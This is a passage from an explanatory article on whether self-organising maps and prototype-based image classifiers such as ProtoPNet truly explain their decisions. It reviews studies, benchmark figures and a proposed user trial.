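| Map | The grid, the winning prototype and component planes | The claim that maps explain themselves |
| Prototype comparison | The winning prototype, its nearest rival and the smallest change that would reverse the decision | Whether exact calculations help more than the display |
| LIME or SHAP | Scores for each feature | Whether the map's own displays beat post-hoc attributions |
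| False map | A map with shuffled labels | Whether a convincing picture has the same effect as a true one |

Each participant would first decide alone, then see the model's decision and the explanation, and decide again. Some applicants would have unusual records, and the model would be wrong about a known share of them. In a final round without explanations, participants would predict the map's decisions about new applicants and about earlier applicants whose debt or savings had been changed. Questions about satisfaction would come last and be scored separately.

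Suppose people catch half of the model's errors without an explanation, and a useful explanation would raise this to 60%. If each person judged a single wrong decision, the trial would need about 390 people per group, or nearly 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several wrong decisions. Each group should include both newcomers and people trained in the display they will use, because experience mattered so much in Marghescu's comparison.

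The claim for SOMs would gain support if people given the map predicted the model's decisions better than people given LIME or SHAP explanations, and also rejected more of the model's errors. If the false map raised confidence as much as the true one, that confidence would come from seeing a picture rather than from what it showed about the model.

Even if the map clearly won the first trial, that wouldn't settle which model the lender should use, because a deep network might itself make fewer mistakes. A second trial could give one group of officers the map with its own displays and another group a deep network with SHAP, with each model at its real accuracy, and compare how many applicants each group judged correctly.

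## Can a map explain a deep network it is joined to?

Designers also join self-organising maps to deep networks, hoping to keep the network's accuracy and gain the map's display. They do this in three main ways, and the map explains a different part of the decision in each.

| Arrangement | Order of steps | What the map can explain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on learned features | Case, network, map, class | Which stored cases are close by the network's measure, and how their labels give the class | Why the network puts those cases close together |
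| Map that prepares the input | Table, map, picture, network, class | Where each feature appears in the picture | How the network reads the picture |
| Map of activations | Case, network, class, with a map of one layer alongside | Which groups of cases the layer separates | Whether the decision depends on those groups |

### A map on learned features

The main reason to put a network before the map is to handle images, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes a classifier that instead measures distances in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and rebuilds the case from them. Those numbers give the case's position in the latent space.

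Manduchi, Hüser and colleagues (2019), in *DPSOM*, measured how much a learned space helps. They sorted images of handwritten digits into 64 clusters and calculated purity, the share of images that show the most common digit in their cluster.

| Method | Purity |
|---|---|
| SOM on pixels | 70.1% |
| K-means on pixels | 84.5% |
| SOM on an autoencoder's features | 87.4% |
| DPSOM, which trains the network and map together | 96.8% |
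| DPSOM without the map term | 96.5% |

DPSOM minimises

loss = reconstruction loss + *γ* × clustering loss + *β* × map loss

The clustering loss favours confident assignments, and the map loss is low when the nodes next to a case's best match also match it well. Leaving out the map loss changes purity by only 0.3 points, so the network provides the accuracy and the grid arranges the clusters for a reader.

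A classifier for microscope images of breast tissue, published in 2024, feeds a network's output into a labelled map. It cuts each image into 28 tiles, and the network turns each tile into 512 numbers. Training makes these numbers more similar for tiles from images with the same diagnosis and less similar for other tiles. The map then gives each tile the majority label of the training tiles on its node, and a vote over the tiles' labels decides the diagnosis.

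A pathologist can see how each tile voted. If 12 of the 28 tiles land on "malignant" nodes, the image is classed as benign, but the pathologist can still examine those 12 tiles and the training tiles they matched. A heatmap would show only which regions influenced the classification.

The network separates the classes before its output reaches the map. Performance fell sharply without the training that pulls tiles with the same diagnosis together, but k-means did about as well as the map. The separate benign and malignant areas on the grid therefore partly result from training the network on diagnoses. Results were also about 10% better when images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test data. This suggests that two tiles can be close because they come from the same patient rather than because they show the same disease, and the map would look the same either way.

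Intensive care is another common application. *SOM-VAE* (2018) put a map in an autoencoder's latent space partly because doctors have to take responsibility for a model's predictions. Manduchi's group extended the idea to 98 measurements from each of 10,559 hospital stays. Their model places a patient's condition on a 16 × 16 map every hour, so the stay becomes a path across the grid. In their illustration, a patient who died and one who survived followed paths through different areas.

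Schlegel, Tavares and Seidl (2025), in their survey *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data*, describe such models as interpretable by design and the paths as very intuitive for clinicians. They also call for ways to measure whether explanations of clusters are faithful, which suggests that there is not yet enough evidence for that description.

Manduchi and colleagues tested whether a patient's position on the map was related to their worst severity score over the next 24 hours. They used normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The map scored 0.11 and k-means scored 0.10. Using 256 nodes lowers the score, so even the nearly pure digit clusters scored only 0.70. Still, a patient's position on the map seems to be a weak guide to how ill they will become.

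### A map that prepares the input

Convolutional networks work best when neighbouring pixels are related, but the columns of a table have no natural layout. TabSOM, by Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, creates one by training a SOM on the table. It finds the centre of the bright area in each feature's component plane and gives the feature its own cell near that point. Each case then becomes a picture in which every feature is a blurred dot, brighter for higher values. Lines join features with similar component planes. For the lender, debt might appear at the top left in every picture, and the dot would be bright for an applicant with a debt of 0.80.

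The researchers compared TabSOM with twelve other ways of turning tables into pictures, using the same network for all of them.

| Data | TabSOM's AUROC | Best other method | TabSOM's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.824 | 0.820 | 1st |
| Breast cancer | 0.991 | 0.990 | 1st |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.885 | 0.918 | 3rd |
| Biodegradable chemicals | 0.910 | 0.918 | 3rd |

Chushig-Muzo and colleagues write in their abstract that TabSOM ranks first or second on every data set, but in their results it ranks third on two of the four. It ranks first on the other two, by margins that are small compared with the variation between runs. They also claim that it has the lowest variance of any method, which is true only for the diabetes data. The benchmark includes no classifier that reads the table directly, so it doesn't show that a lender would gain anything by turning records into pictures.

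The map explains the layout of the picture, and TabSOM's importance score does not involve the network. Another TabSOM tool does involve it, turning each of the map's prototypes into a picture, running the network on it and recording the predicted probability. Colouring the grid with these probabilities shows how the network responds to 64 profiles. On the diabetes data, the predicted risk rose almost steadily with glucose.

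These are the network's real outputs, so the display is faithful for the profiles it covers. It is less reliable for showing the effect of a single feature, because features change together across a map. Suppose the lender's network ignored savings, but the prototypes with high savings also had low debt. A chart of predicted risk against savings would still slope downwards, because of the difference in debt. The researchers attribute some of the dips and spikes in their own charts to overlaps of this kind.

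### A map of a trained network's activations

A map can also be an instrument for inspecting a network that somebody else has built. d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, trained a 15 × 15 map on the values in each layer of a network, then looked at where the cases in a labelled group landed. If the group is spread over the nodes in the same way as everyone else, the map gives no sign that the layer distinguishes it. The measure is relative entropy:

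Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*)

For each node, *P* is the share of the group's cases that fall on it, and *Q* is the share of all cases that do. Suppose a map of one of the lender's layers has two nodes, each holding half of all applicants. If homeowners split 90 to 10 between the nodes, their relative entropy is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37, using natural logarithms. If they split evenly, it is zero.

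One of the networks predicted from painters' biographies whether a major museum showed their work, with 72.6% accuracy. The relative entropy of the two predicted classes rose towards the output, as expected if the network gradually separates them. Painters from Florence stood out in the last layer, while those from New York City stood out in the first, probably because the New York painters' biographies use distinctive words.

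These scores are hard to compare when some groups are small. Some artistic movements had little more than 20 painters, who can occupy only a fraction of the map's 225 nodes. If the full data set were spread evenly over the map, even 20 painters picked at random would score at least 2.4, whereas the two predicted classes never scored above 0.52. A group's score therefore needs to be compared with the scores of random groups of the same size.

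A layer may also carry information that later layers ignore. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, ethnic groups scored higher on average than genders. d'Aquin took this as a sign that ethnicity mattered more to the predictions, but acknowledged that the groups in the data might differ in age. A stronger test would be to change the activations and check whether the output changes, as in the experiment that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". d'Aquin's method also needs labelled groups, whereas sparse autoencoders are used to look for concepts that nobody has labelled.

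In *Locality Guided Neural Networks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Tan, Khan and Guan (2020) built the grid into the network itself. They arranged each layer's filters, the pattern detectors of a convolutional network, on a grid and made each filter share part of its gradient with its neighbours. Neighbouring filters then learned similar patterns, and accuracy on a set of small photographs rose slightly, from 72.0% to 72.5% in one network. They first tried to include competition between filters but dropped it because it slowed learning, so an ordered grid evidently doesn't require competitive learning. The ordering makes a layer easier to survey but doesn't explain any particular decision.

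### The network sets the distances

A map built on a network's learned features shows which stored cases are near a given case, but the network determines which cases count as near. In the lender's two-unit network, applicants with quite different records can have the same values for both hidden units, so the map places them together.

| | Years in work | Debt | Savings | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
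| Current applicant | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Past applicant A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Past applicant B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A map of the two units would put all three applicants at the same point. This is faithful to the network, because it gives them all the same score of −0.2. But B had three times the current applicant's savings, so if the lender presented B's record as a perfect match, the applicant would reasonably ask how the two were alike.

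A prototype at (0.5, 0.8) also has no single value for debt, because it fits a debt of 0.70, 0.80 or 1.00, depending on the other features. The component planes would show units 1 and 2 instead of debt and savings. An autoencoder's decoder could translate the prototype back into a loan record, but it would return only one of the many records that fit. The lender could complete the explanation by printing the formulas for the two units beside the map, but with hundreds of features from a deep network, those formulas would make up most of the model.

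An ordinary map also limits the effect of small changes in the input. If an applicant's record moves by a distance of 0.01, its distance to any prototype changes by at most 0.01. Learned features lack this safeguard, because a deep network can turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in its features. Two cases that look identical to a person can therefore end up far apart.

### ProtoPNet and its critics

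Researchers have examined this problem most closely in ProtoPNet, the image classifier that compares parts of a picture with stored patches. It has no grid, but its explanations depend on learned distances in the same way. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each region. ProtoPNet compares every vector with every prototype:

similarity = log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + *ε*))

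Here *d* is the distance and *ε* is a tiny constant. A distance of 1 gives a score of 0.69, and a distance of about 0.02 gives a score of 4. The model keeps each prototype's highest score and combines these scores to choose a class. At the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest real patch from the prototype's class, so that a reader can look at the patch.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that this explanation works only if the model treats patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested both directions on photographs of birds.

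In one experiment, researchers changed pixels by at most 3% of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. It still classified all the altered pictures correctly, so a user checking only the answers would have missed the mismatch. The researchers designed the changes to cause this failure, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary explanations go wrong.

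Their other experiment, which needed no attacker, trained ProtoPNet on bird pictures in which half of the species appeared only in heavily JPEG-compressed images. Such compression leaves faint traces. When they showed the network uncompressed pictures of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same. The network had been relying partly on the compression, but its explanation only located the match correctly on a part of the bird, without indicating what had matched.

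This could easily happen by accident in a hospital that collects its malignant images from one scanner and its benign ones from another. A map of such images might show two clean regions, each full of convincing examples, that reflect the scanner rather than the disease. Hoffmann and colleagues do not reject prototypes altogether. They found that training on altered images made the explanations more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy. The objection also fits HIVE's finding that people's similarity ratings had little relation to the models' scores.

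The choice of network matters too. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two pictures of birds in which the original ProtoPNet, attached to a vision transformer, matched its top prototypes mostly to the background, while newer designs matched theirs to parts of the bird. Two pictures are weak evidence, and the background matches might accurately reflect what the network relied on.

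### Every standard convolutional classifier has prototypes

If prototypes were enough to make a model explainable, ordinary image classifiers would already qualify. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, proved that a standard convolutional classifier can be rewritten as a prototype model. Such a network averages its feature vectors **h** over the *R* regions of the picture, then multiplies the average by a weight vector **c** for each class. The order of these steps makes no difference:

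(average of **h**₁, …, **h***ᵣ*) · **c** = average of (**h**₁ · **c**, …, **h***ᵣ* · **c**)

If two regions score 3 and 1 for "sparrow", the class score is 2 either way. Each weight vector can therefore serve as a prototype, with the product measuring similarity to it.

These built-in prototypes are poor examples of their classes. The researchers measured the cosine between each prototype and its class's data, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. They also replaced the final layer with five k-means prototypes per class.

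| | Handwritten digits | Ten kinds of object | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, built-in prototypes | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Cosine, k-means prototypes | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy, original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy, k-means prototypes | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, ProtoPNet | 99.4% | 72.7% | 66.4% |

A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, so the built-in prototypes point well away from the cases they are meant to represent. The k-means prototypes are much closer and reduce accuracy by at most half a point. A SOM could replace k-means here and add an ordered grid.

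Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that these networks are not inherently black boxes and that reinterpretation can make them less opaque. The theorem also supports a less hopeful reading, that being a prototype model is too weak a standard of explainability, because rewriting the network changes none of its outputs and reveals nothing new about its features. The k-means version provides better examples, but the network still determines the distances to them.

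### Scoring prototypes by computer

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, introduced ProtoScore, which averages nine measures scored from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for two models trained on heartbeat recordings, each with four prototypes. MAP and MSP are the methods that produced them.

| Measure | What it rewards | A MAP model | An MSP model |
|---|---|---|---|
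| Correctness | Cases and their prototypes get the same prediction | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Consistency | Retraining gives similar prototypes | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Continuity | Slight noise leaves the matching prototype unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contrastivity | Prototypes are far apart | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Covariate complexity | Prototypes fit their own clusters and no others | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Compactness | There are few prototypes | 0.79 | 0.79 |
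| Confidence | Cases lie close to their prototypes | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Input completeness | Every cluster has a typical prototype | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Cohesion | The latent space has distinct clusters | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The best average score in any of the tests was 0.76, but the separate scores are more informative. The MSP model's prototypes always agreed with its predictions, but none was typical of a cluster, so they would mislead a reader who took them for representative heartbeats. A low consistency score means that retraining the model could give a doctor quite different examples. The formula for compactness, exp(−0.08 × (number of prototypes − 1)), would give a 10 × 10 map a score of almost zero, although neighbouring nodes on a map are easier to understand than a hundred unrelated examples.

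ProtoScore doesn't test the objection about learned similarity, because it calculates most of its distances in the latent space. Monke and colleagues also leave out a measure of how completely the explanation covers the model's reasoning, because they consider a prototype model's explanation equivalent to the model. The explanation does cover the comparison with the prototypes, but not the network that produces the features. A ProtoPNet that relied on compression could score well on all nine measures.

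Removing prototypes tests their link to the decision more directly. *Beyond Patches* (2025) reports how far accuracy falls when the three most important concepts are removed. For ProtoPNet, the fall was between 32% and 39% on cars and birds. In the paper's own model, adding a module that extracts a few distinct concepts increased the fall on birds from 4.9% to 55.6%.

A large fall confirms that the model needed those concepts, but a small fall can occur even when the explanation is correct. If a model relied equally on 100 prototypes, removing any three would hardly matter, even if the explanation listed all 100 correctly. Consistent with this, the score for the top concepts tended to be higher when the model had fewer prototypes.

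### Making the learned similarity readable

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of models that compare parts of images, says it is still unclear whether a high similarity score reflects colour, shape or both. One proposal is to have a vision-language model describe the match, for example as a bird's head with orange and blue colouring. The caption is easy to read, but it describes what the vision-language model detects in the patch, which may not be what the classifier used. For example, it would probably not have mentioned the JPEG compression.

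With separate prototypes for colour, shape and texture, the classifier itself would show which kind of resemblance each score measures. The review also suggests combining prototypes with concept-bottleneck models, which first estimate named properties and then classify from those. A map could use the same approach. For breast tissue, a network could estimate properties such as cell size, and the map could compare cases by these values alone. Its component planes would then be labelled with named properties, and the exact counterfactuals available for loan records would also be available for tissue, expressed as changes in cell size instead of pixels.

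The labels would still need testing, since a network trained to estimate cell size might partly measure something else. A simple check, suggested by the JPEG experiment, is to compress an image and see whether the estimated cell size changes.
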